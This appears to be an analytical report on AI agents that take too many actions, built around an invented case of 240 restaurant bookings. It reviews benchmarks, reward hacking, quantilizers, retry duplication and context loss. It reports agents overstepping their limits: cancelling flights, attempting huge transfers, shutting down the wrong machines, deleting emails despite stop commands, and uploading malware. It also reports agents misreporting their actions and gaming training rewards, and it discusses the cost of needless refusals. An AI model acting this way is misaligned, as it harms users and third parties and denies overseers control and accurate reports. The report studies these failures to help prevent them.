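*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the consumer case. Its 42 simulated environments include tools that send emails, cancel flights and transfer money. The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, a single change means the agent should refuse or ask. If the task calls for action, the agent passes this second version only if it says explicitly that it is stopping and has not taken the critical action.

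An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The 17 models averaged 45.7%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%.

The next table breaks this down by the type of problem. The averages are simple means of the 17 models' scores.

| Problem | Example | Average | Best model |
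|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% | 69% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail": archive, delete or unsubscribe? | 39% | 53% (GLM-5) |
| Contradictory request | A flight out of Paris on the day of travel to Paris | 33% | 69% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| High stakes, no sign of thought | "Post my salary details to the company Slack channel" | 36% | 53% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
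| No suitable tool | A file conversion with tools that can only read the new format | 67% | 97% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Essential tool fails | The third step of four always returns an error | 56% | 76% (GPT-5.5) |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 28% | 40% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Risk found on the way | Files in a folder to be emptied carry a "do not delete" tag | 55% | 74% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

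The first two rows correspond to the gaps over target and action in the dinner request. Models were better at noticing missing information than ambiguous wording, and "make sure we have somewhere good" is more ambiguous than incomplete. They did best when they lacked the right tool, but that offers little protection here because the dinner agent's booking tool works.

The fourth row covers some of the price gap, because the researchers raised the stakes of certain tasks by increasing the amount of money involved. They deliberately left out volume. In their instructions for writing these tasks, they say a user could plausibly order 200 times the usual quantity of something routine, so a large number alone is no reason to stop. That is fair when the user supplies the number, but in the dinner example the agent supplies it, and the benchmark wouldn't detect the problem. An agent passes the version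 in which it should act if it takes the required actions and gives a suitable reply. Repeated calls don't count against it, so an agent that booked the right table and then 239 others would apparently pass.

Liu and colleagues found no sign that models are more careful when an action changes something in the world. Where the agent should have stopped, it did so correctly in 58.5% of tasks that called for an action, such as sending or deleting, and in 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report. Refusal rates differed by one percentage point, and seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task called for an action.

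Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent carried out the action and then told the user it had declined. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

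Each model attempted each task once, and overall scores have a margin of error of about ±5.5 points, so the ranking of models with close scores means little. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier.

### Assumptions that a search could correct

Zhao and colleagues tested newer models, which do far better on one kind of false assumption. They wrote 16 requests that each name a record, such as Sophia Silva's reservation, and gave the agent a search tool and an irreversible action. Sometimes two records matched instead of one, and the agent had no way to know which one the user meant. They also varied how much the search revealed about the second match, and ran each agent 80 times in each condition.

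When the search found one matching record, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 80% of runs on average. When it listed two matches, they went ahead in 20%, which is better but still too often. When it displayed one match but reported a total of two, they went ahead in 54%. Most of the agents could state the total correctly when the researchers asked them separately, yet most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs.

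The newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) opened the second record every time the search reported one, and never acted in those cases. They still acted in 96% to 100% of the clear cases, so on this task at least, caution about doubtful requests rarely stopped them from acting on good ones.

Their caution needed something to set it off. If the search returned the first match and gave no hint of another, the same models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues show that no agent could have done better without asking. An agent's choices depend only on what it can read. If everything it can read is the same whether there is one record or two, then

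P(acts before asking | two records) = P(acts before asking | one record).

A more cautious prompt can make the agent ask more often, but it does so equally whether or not the agent needs to ask, so it can't improve the agent's timing.

The same reasoning applies to repeat purchases. If a shopping agent has lost track of its earlier orders, as Mona may have done, and the shop's software doesn't list them, the agent has the same evidence before the tenth order as before the first. It is then just as likely to buy, however good the model is.

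An AI model examined the source code of 418 search tools. Among those from real toolkits that limit how many results they return, about two in five don't indicate when there are more. Most of these return at least ten results, though, so a simple conflict between two records would still show up.

The team measured the damage this can do by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 customer-service tasks from a standard retail test. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. In a smaller trial, two of the newest models did so in about one in five.

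### When a user's assurance helps

People often add a sentence to reassure the assistant, and its effect depends on what it is about. In a second set of tasks, the user might ask the assistant to delete a folder that contains one file. Even after a search showed the file, 27 agents that reliably carried out clear requests went ahead in 67% of runs. When the user had added "It is empty", they went ahead in only 28%. The false statement gave the agents something to check against the record, and the mismatch made them stop more often.

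An assurance about *other* records had the opposite effect. When two reservations matched, adding "There is only one" raised the rate from 65% to 78% among 18 reliable agents, even though the search reported a total of two. These agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were looking at but accepted claims about other records without checking.

For the dinner request, the finding modestly supports including a sentence such as "we don't have a table yet". The sentence is true at first but becomes false once the first booking is confirmed, so an agent that checked it against its own bookings would have a reason to stop at one. Nobody has tested this on repeated bookings, and the claim in the folder experiment was false from the start.

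### What caution costs

An agent could avoid every wrong guess by asking about all five gaps, but the invented user would then have to answer questions about the neighbourhood, the hour, the cuisine, the fee and the number of tables, and would probably open a booking app instead. The agents in these studies mostly err by acting too readily. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the average model correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where it should act, but only 59.1% of those where it should stop.

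Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 91.7% of the clear tasks, where it should act, and 43.6% of the tasks where it should stop. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the tasks where it should stop (79.0%) than on the clear ones (76.5%). It failed on 23.5% of the clear tasks, nearly three times as many as Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these failures were presumably mistakes in using the tools, so its rate of needless questions and refusals was probably lower than 23.5%.

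An agent that fails to stop properly doesn't always take the unwanted action. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it did not act, but never said so. A user in that position may arrive at a restaurant believing a table is booked.

A blunt instruction to be careful can also stop agents from acting when they have no reason to ask. Zhao and colleagues added a line telling agents to do only what the user's words authorise. When the search reported a second match without showing it, the share of runs in which the earlier agents acted fell from 54% to 9%. But for most of these agents, the line also reduced that share by more than 20 percentage points when there was only one record and nothing to clarify.

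Looking something up is often less trouble than asking the user. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of the doubtful cases and nearly all of the clear ones. The extra check used some computing time but didn't take up any of the user's time.

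Sometimes only the user can supply the missing information, and asking a good question can leave the task completion rate almost unchanged. In the retail test, the researchers tried a search tool that required a street address whenever two customers matched. With simulated users who knew their address, the agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer, and never touched the wrong account. The answer to the question has to distinguish between the possibilities. The two newest models in that test made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the right customer, and ten followed an answer that couldn't have.

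In the dinner example, "Shall I go ahead?" would be a poor question because a user who thinks there is one table will say yes. It would be better for the assistant to say, "I have a table for six at seven o'clock. Do you want another one as a backup?" The user then knows a table is already booked and can say how many they want. Whether the assistant should interrupt the user even with this question depends on how bad a wrong guess would be.

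## Why doing more looks better to the assistant than doing enough

A wrong guess about quantity does harm, but the dinner agent acts as though it does none. With a few assumed numbers, we can work out how many tables the agent should have booked and why a 240th table could still look like an improvement to it.

### When another booking stops being worthwhile

Suppose a suitable table is worth V = $500 to the user, and each booking has a probability p = 0.3 of proving suitable. Suppose also that the bookings succeed or fail independently, and that nobody learns which ones suit until Saturday. The party can eat only one dinner, so the nth booking helps only if all the earlier ones turn out to be unsuitable. The expected value it adds is

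V × p × (1 − p)^(n−1).

The first booking adds $500 × 0.3 = $150, and each later one adds 70% as much as the one before. Each also costs about $30 on average, because one in four carries a no-show fee of $120 for six people. The agent should continue while the next booking adds more than $30. The fifth adds $36 and the sixth $25, so it should stop at five.

| Bookings | Chance that at least one suits | Value added by the last booking | Total value minus total cost |
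|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $150 | $120 |
| 2 | 51% | $105 | $195 |
| 5 | 83% | $36 | $266 |
| 6 | 88% | $25 | $261 |
| 10 | 97% | $6 | $186 |
| 20 | 99.9% | $0.17 | −$100 |
| 240 | almost 100% | almost nothing | −$6,700 |

After the fifth booking, the other 235 add at most 500 × 0.7^5 = $84 between them and cost about 235 × $30 = $7,050. (The model charges $30 even for the table the party uses, which slightly overstates the cost but doesn't change the stopping point.)

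If the agent counts the cost of each booking as zero, the last column no longer matters and every further booking looks like a gain, even the 240th, which adds about 10^−35 dollars. A cost of one cent per booking would stop the agent at 27.

Booking five tables is right only if the agent considers just the user's money. CBS News reported that $25 a person doesn't cover a restaurant's loss on a no-show, so an empty table for six costs the restaurant more than $150. The second booking adds $105 for the user and is certain to leave one table empty. An agent that counted the restaurants' losses in full would therefore book one table.

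The answer also changes if the agent can learn straight away whether a booking suits the user, for example by messaging them. It should then book one at a time and stop at the first that suits. This takes 1/p = 3.3 bookings on average, and more than 20 in fewer than one case in a thousand.

This model shows that an agent can pursue exactly the goal the user gave it, get slightly closer with every step, and still do far too much. It describes the incentive, and language models may not perform the calculation. The values of V and p are invented, and it is generous to assume that bookings fail independently, since a table at the wrong hour is often wrong for the same reason as the next one.

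### What the developers have documented

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported models that go too far in order to finish a task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol goes beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

OpenAI tested this with records of its internal coding work. It cut each record off partway and had both models produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often. That level covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low, but saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model for real work.

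OpenAI traces most of this misbehaviour to a mix of overeagerness and "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". On that assumption, the dinner agent was allowed to book a second table because nobody had told it not to.

In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them under the names it had, so it picked three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. Although the model acted on the authorised number of machines, it exceeded its permission by choosing different ones.

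In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for the same reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also sometimes failed to report its actions accurately.

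Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. That would fit a single drive to finish that made the model both more thorough and more intrusive. But OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause, and the public evidence is thin because these accounts all draw on one Wall Street Journal report. That report did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes.

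Anthropic's reports describe similar behaviour. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, the company found that Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the gym agent, was too eager at times and in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Anthropic's later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview described a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

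The most serious cases come from four security exercises in which a configuration error gave Claude models access to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, tried to sign up for an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number, and when that failed, it switched to a free email provider. It used the new address to upload malicious software to a public library of code, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning that the model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

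None of these examples involves an agent that repeatedly bought the same thing. Purchases may also be safer than coding in this respect, because OpenAI trains its models to follow rules on when to ask for confirmation. On a test of how well models follow these rules, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions.

### How training could leave out the cost

AI companies train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes behaviour that scores well more likely.

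A training task might award one point if a simulated party ends up with a suitable table, and nothing otherwise. With the numbers from the stopping model, an agent that books one table earns 0.30 points on average, one that books five earns 0.83, and one that books twenty earns 0.999. If the simulated restaurants charge nothing and there is no penalty for empty tables, training favours the agent that books twenty. The grader could deduct 0.06 points per booking, which is $30 as a share of $500, to make five the best number again.

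This explanation is conjecture. The developers have documented the behaviour but have not traced it to a scoring rule of this kind. OpenAI only suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase. It also observed that the effects can be stronger when the model's instructions emphasise persistence.

Research on training gives the conjecture some general support. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a finding by Gao and colleagues that when a model is trained too hard on an imperfect score, the score keeps rising while the real quality of its output levels off and then falls. The table of bookings shows the same pattern, with the chance of success still rising after the total value has peaked. The survey calls this decline a "structural guarantee", which seems too strong, since a score that subtracted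 the right amount for each booking would not produce it here. The research is also about the amount of training, so it doesn't directly show what happens when an agent takes more actions within one task.

Developers have a good reason to reward persistence, because agents often fail by giving up. In *BixBench3* (2026), a test of long computational-biology tasks, the lowest-scoring attempts ended prematurely about twice as often as attempts in general and fell into repetitive retry loops 2.2 times as often. Of the 65 attempts in the top-scoring group, only one stopped early and none looped. A grader of such tasks would penalise looping indirectly, because an agent stuck in a loop rarely finishes the analysis. The dinner agent's repeat bookings all succeed, so a grader that checks only whether a table was booked would never penalise them.

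Training and test environments could also teach an agent that its actions have no consequences. A purchase in a simulated shop uses no real money, and a model that mistakes a real shop for a simulated one might behave as it did in training. OpenAI raises the related possibility that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

Anthropic's investigation suggests that this can't be the full explanation. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated while it attacked real systems. Anthropic edited the record to include clearer signs that the systems were real, then reran the model from various points. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At least in this case, the belief that nothing was real seems to have been partly an excuse.

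Anthropic also searched the model's training for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour reduced it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture, though it concerns the model's excuses more than its persistence. However, Anthropic has separately said that it is working to fix or remove training environments that do reward misaligned behaviour.

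A flawed score could plausibly teach an agent to book five or ten tables when the user wanted one, but it is a poor explanation for 240, which probably needs some other cause as well. Going from one booking to five raises the average score by 53 points out of 100, but going from 20 to 240 raises it by less than a tenth of a point. Such a small difference would be almost undetectable in training, and even a slight penalty for computing time would outweigh it.

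### Stopping at good enough

If the problem is that the agent always prefers more, an obvious remedy is an agent that settles for enough. Researchers call this *satisficing*: accepting any action whose expected result clears a set threshold. In the stopping model, an agent that needs an 80% chance of a suitable table can stop at five bookings. It needs 13 bookings for a 99% chance and 20 for 99.9%. No number of bookings reaches 100%, which is what "make sure" literally means.

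A threshold sets a minimum but no maximum. Five bookings meet the 80% threshold and so do 240, so a satisficing agent has no reason to prefer the smaller number unless its designer adds a rule such as "take the cheapest plan that qualifies".

Putting a ceiling on the goal doesn't help either. The dinner goal already has one, because a second suitable table adds nothing to the $500. But an agent that maximises its *chance* of reaching the ceiling can still improve that chance without end, by booking another table or by checking again that the restaurants have the reservations.

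A more exotic objection is that a satisficing agent might hand its task to a maximising one, since maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, raises this problem and presents a proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that may avoid it.

### Quantilizers

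Taylor proposes the *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of actions, γ, which might describe what a human would do and how often. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%.

Suppose 1,000 human assistants received the dinner request, and 900 booked one table, 90 booked two, nine booked three, and one booked 240. An agent that ignores the downsides of extra bookings and picks the plan with the highest chance of success always books 240. A 0.1-quantilizer copies an assistant chosen at random from the 100 who booked the most, so it books two tables 90% of the time, three tables 9% of the time, and 240 tables 1% of the time.

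The human assistants book 0.347 unnecessary tables each on average, and the quantilizer books 3.47, exactly ten times as many. Taylor proved that it can't do worse than this. A q-quantilizer makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of γ.

The bound holds even for costs that nobody thought to measure. The designer needs to know only that the people in the sample rarely leave many tables empty, not what an empty table costs a restaurant. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's further result that no other method gets more utility under the same limit on how much more likely any action can become. The quantilizer imitates people at q = 1, but in this sample it books 240 tables every time at q = 0.001.

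Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent loop has a similar problem. Suppose the agent makes a new choice after each booking, and human assistants at that point stop 90% of the time and book another table 10% of the time. If the agent's utility ignores cost, "book another" ranks above "stop" and makes up the entire top 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer then chooses it at every step and never stops. People often make this choice once, but the chance of a person making it 239 times in a row is 0.1^239. To keep the protection, the agent would have to quantilize over complete plans for the evening instead of single tool calls.

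Quantilizing also needs a trustworthy distribution to sample from. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, compares it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is very likely safe. The essay then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Restaurant bookings are an easier case than most because reservation companies have records of how many tables people book for an evening, though someone would first have to remove the bookings made by scalpers' bots.

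*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that methods for making an agent optimise less strongly are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict all planning and execution and so reduce performance significantly. This is persuasive for an agent that designs experiments or writes software, where the best plan may be one that few people would think of, but less so for one that makes dinner reservations, where the ordinary plan is usually fine.

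The same document is more positive about *myopic* training, which scores an action without counting results beyond a limited horizon. In tests on language-model agents, combining this with an overseer's approval avoided some multi-step reward hacking. The dinner agent's score for the second booking would depend on whether an overseer approved of it at the time, so the agent would gain nothing from a slightly better chance on Saturday. The overseer would still need to know that the party already had a table.

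### Tests of runaway optimisation

These theories describe idealised agents that maximise a utility, and a language model may not behave like one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models drift towards maximising when a task calls for moderation. They used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in four text simulations:

- harvesting a resource that regrows more slowly if the model takes too much
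- keeping one level, such as a bodily need, close to a target despite random disturbances
- keeping two independent levels close to their targets
- dividing a harvest of up to ten units per step between two goals, each of which earns less per unit the more the model has already collected

Each model ran ten trials of 100 steps. At every step the model chose one or two whole numbers and received the new state and its rewards as text. It could see the full history of the trial. A model lost reward if it pushed a level far past its target.

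Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. With two, they often behaved sensibly at first, then pushed one level far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels within about ten units of the target of 100 for most of the first 41 steps shown. It then added to the second level at almost every step and finished 227 units above the target. In another trial, it consumed more and more, reaching 325 units in a single step near the end, and finished 10,978 units above the target.

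The harvesting task with two goals went wrong in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one stretch with an almost even split, then put all ten units into the first goal at every step and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A sentence in the instructions about the benefit of balance improved performance, but some trials still failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model flipped into this behaviour, it usually did not recover.

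The results are suggestive, but the experiments were very different from a shopping agent's work in 2026. The models were small even for early 2025, when the team did most of the work at a hackathon. The researchers identified the failures by reading the records by hand, and they present selected examples without an overall failure rate. They also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged maximising. The simulation most similar to booking one table and stopping is probably the one with a single level. Both models handled it well and were able to do nothing when the level was already high enough.

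The researchers offer several explanations without settling on one. Models may have learned in training that more is better and fall back on this when they are uncertain. Training that adds up separate scores could also encourage a model to neglect one goal. If a model divides ten units between two goals and its score is the plain sum, 10 + 0 is as good as 5 + 5. If each goal instead adds the square root of what it receives, an even split scores higher, at √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, than putting everything into one goal, at √10 ≈ 3.16. A long, repetitive task may also shift the model's internal state in ways that make its behaviour more erratic.

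The explanation most relevant to repeat bookings is what Pihlakas and Kuriakose call *self-imitation drift*. A language model predicts what comes next from the text before it, and after many steps most of that text is a record of its own actions. It may then start to continue the pattern instead of following the original instruction. Forgetting probably didn't cause the failures in their tests, because the context window was far from full when they began. Andon Labs, by contrast, attributed Mona's repeat orders to forgetting.

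Self-imitation could also explain why an agent would go on to make 240 bookings when almost all the benefit comes from the first few, which the stopping model does not explain. If so, penalizing each extra booking might not be enough. The models in these tests could see their rewards at every step, and they carried on past the point where continuing reduced those rewards.

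## Why repeated actions do not stop by themselves

An agent whose goal is to book only one table can still book several if it can't tell that one is already booked. It may never have received the confirmation, or it may have lost its record of the booking. Another copy of the agent, or an earlier run of the same one, may have made the booking.

### A booking that times out

Suppose, in another invented case, that an agent sets out to book a single table for six at seven o'clock.

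1. The agent sends the booking call.
2. The restaurant's booking service reserves the table and sends back a confirmation.
3. The network loses the confirmation. After 30 seconds without an answer, the software around the model stops waiting and adds a timeout error to the conversation.
4. The model reads the error, concludes that the booking failed and sends the call again.
5. The service can't distinguish the second call from a new order, so it reserves a second table.

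The error at step 4 fits three situations. The first request may never have arrived, it may have succeeded without the agent hearing back, or the service may still be processing it. The agent can check the user's reservations before trying again, which works in the first two situations if the list is up to date. In the third, the list is still empty when the agent checks, so the agent books again and both requests go through.

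*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't solve the third situation unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose an agent always rebooks within T minutes when the first request has been lost. If the request is only slow and takes effect after T, the agent sees the same information up to that point, so it still rebooks and the user ends up with two tables. An agent that never rebooks avoids this, but leaves the user with no table when a request is lost.

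Li, a researcher at Microsoft, measured how often agents make such duplicates in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and social media. The simulation introduced faults into requests and kept a record, hidden from the agents, of what really happened. The table shows how often the agents duplicated an action after each kind of fault.

| What happened to the first request | What the agent saw | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
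|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply disappeared | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It succeeded, but the server reported a failure | Error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in progress | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

In the last row, the agent made one correct call and saw no error, so it had no reason to suspect a duplicate.

These rates apply only to runs with a fault, since the agents made no duplicates in runs without one. But every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once, which few real users would think to write. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests still in progress.

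Waiting before the second attempt did not help in practice. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then retried a request still in progress made a duplicate. Nearly all of them were checking a list that updates with a delay. They allowed for that delay, but counted it from the error instead of from the unknown moment when the request would take effect. Among the strongest models, agents with no way to look up the result made duplicates in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% for agents that could, because those without a lookup usually asked a simulated human operator.

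The model may play no part in the retry. Many programs automatically resend a failed request. When Li added this feature, with up to three resends, the share of faulted runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software made the duplicates before the model saw any result.

One lost confirmation leads to two tables, which is a long way from 240. Suppose every request succeeds, the network loses each confirmation with probability r, and the agent repeats the call until it receives one. It then makes

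1 / (1 − r)

bookings on average. At r = 10%, that is 1.1 bookings. To average 240, the network would have to lose 99.6% of confirmations, and nothing could limit the retries. Timeouts alone are therefore a plausible cause of a double booking, but an unlikely cause of hundreds.

### What an idempotency key prevents

An *idempotency key* is a label sent with a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. In the timed-out booking, the agent would attach a key, say K1, to its first call. The service reserves the table and stores K1 with the confirmation. When the second call arrives with K1, the service finds the stored entry and resends the original confirmation instead of reserving another table. If the first request is still in progress, the service carries out only one of the two copies. The agent can safely repeat the call with K1 until it gets an answer.

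In a version of the simulation where every action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of faulted runs without extra prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents resent the original key 432 times after a timeout on a request still in progress, and none of these retries created a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first call had no key, 68% created a duplicate. The other duplicates came from two retries where the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

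A small change in wording can lead a model to choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. The test covered only four synthetic tasks and used phrasings the researchers chose, so it is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is.

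Even perfect use of keys leaves a larger gap, because a key identifies a request and not the goal behind it. After the timeout, the model might try half past seven instead, or a different restaurant. That is a new request, so it gets a new key and the service accepts it. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key as

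k = hash(agent, type of action, details of the request, time period).

A hash function always turns the same input into the same short code. A retry with unchanged details in the same period therefore has the same key, but a change from 7:00 to 7:30 produces a different one. The model can't reuse K1 for the changed request, because Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, which rejects an old key sent with new details.

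Every booking in the original dinner example was a new request, so idempotency keys would have prevented none of the 239 extra ones.

### 15,000 calls over one bad record

An agent can also run up a large bill without completing anything. In September, Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, published a review of the year's AI incidents, *AI risk and resilience* (2026). One case study describes an accounting agent that entered a runaway loop with no attacker involved, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). In less than an hour, the agent made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software). The calls cost about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

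Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail and attributes it to Mandiant's report. A global financial-services provider had deployed the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted null value, a field without usable data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another instead of handing the record to a person, and each attempt set off a burst of paid calls. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, which Churchill believes is why the loop disrupted transactions as well as wasting money.

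The calls cost about $3.30 each, and the agent made more than four a second. At that pace, the dinner agent would have made its 240 bookings in under a minute, before most users saw the first confirmation email.

Unlike the timed-out booking, this case began with an accurate error message. The formatting tool had failed, and trying again after a real failure doesn't duplicate anything. Retrying makes sense when the fault is temporary, but a corrupted record will presumably cause the same failure every time. An idempotency key wouldn't have helped if each correction was different. The agent needed a rule to stop after a few failures, or a cap on its calls.

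Ordinary testing might well have caught the problem. The company could have given the agent a corrupted record before giving it access to live accounts, much as Li deliberately breaks requests. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught it, since nobody attacked the system, and that is right about tests that imitate attackers.

Mandiant's report draws on its own field observations, which makes the basic account fairly credible, although the company is anonymous. The null value is less certain because Help Net Security doesn't mention it, and Churchill, who runs a firm with its own fleet of agents, uses the story to recommend the firm's approach to controls.

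### When the agent forgets

Each cycle of the agent loop adds text to the conversation, so a long task can fill the context window. The software then has to shorten the conversation by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary (*compaction*).

Suppose the agent books a table early on and then keeps reading reviews for the user. When the context window fills, the summary might read: "The user wants a table for six on Saturday. Several good restaurants have availability." Both sentences are true, but they leave out the booking. The model continues from the summary, where the request appears unfulfilled, and books a second table. If the next summary also omits the bookings, the model books a third. Andon Labs blamed a similar loss of memory for Mona's repeated orders.

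A summary can also omit an instruction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, believes this happened when her OpenClaw agent deleted her email in February 2026. She had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and it worked well enough that she trusted it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it access to her real, overfull inbox and asked it to suggest what to delete or archive, according to poweredbyai.app's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). In a post of 23 February, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she wrote that she had also told it to "confirm before acting".

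The agent began deleting emails without asking. Yue sent commands from her phone to stop it, but it carried on, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it, "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue thinks the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. This would explain why the agent behaved well for weeks and then failed. A small test inbox may never have filled the context window, so the earlier success revealed little about how the agent would behave once the window was full. But models also sometimes disregard instructions that are still in their context. A log of the text the model received before the first deletion would show whether the agent had lost its instructions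 or disregarded them.

The evidence for the deletions is Yue's own account and her screenshots of the stop commands that the agent ignored. Her account is believable because she is a named specialist with little to gain from a story that embarrassed her, but she is the only source. The case also doesn't involve duplication, since an agent can delete each email only once. The agent apparently lost a restriction on what it could do, rather than a record of what it had done. A booking agent that lost either one could book unwanted tables.

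Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the user's instructions out of the text that the software summarises and sending them to the model in full every time. The model may still fail to follow them.

### Several agents, or the same agent again

Some products split a large task among *sub-agents*, which are separate runs of a model that work at the same time, each with its own context window. For the dinner request, a main agent might start three sub-agents, one each for Italian, Japanese and French restaurants, and tell each to find a good restaurant and book a table for six on Saturday. Each sub-agent would follow its instructions and stop after one booking, but the user would end up with three tables.

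Checking for existing bookings first doesn't reliably prevent duplicate bookings. If three sub-agents check the user's reservations at noon, they all find nothing, and a few seconds later all three book. It is safer to let the sub-agents only search and leave the booking to the main agent.

A scheduled agent can repeat a task in a similar way, with the runs spread over days. Imagine that the user asks an assistant to keep checking that Saturday's dinner is arranged. The software wakes the agent every half hour, and each run begins with the original instruction and an empty conversation. Unless something tells the agent about the earlier booking, it makes a new one. From Monday to Friday, that comes to

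48 runs a day × 5 days = 240 bookings.

This is the simplest way to reach the number of bookings in the dinner example, and it doesn't require a model that keeps looking for a better restaurant. Each run makes one reasonable booking and ends. Software that restarts an agent from the beginning after a crash can cause the same problem, though usually on a smaller scale.

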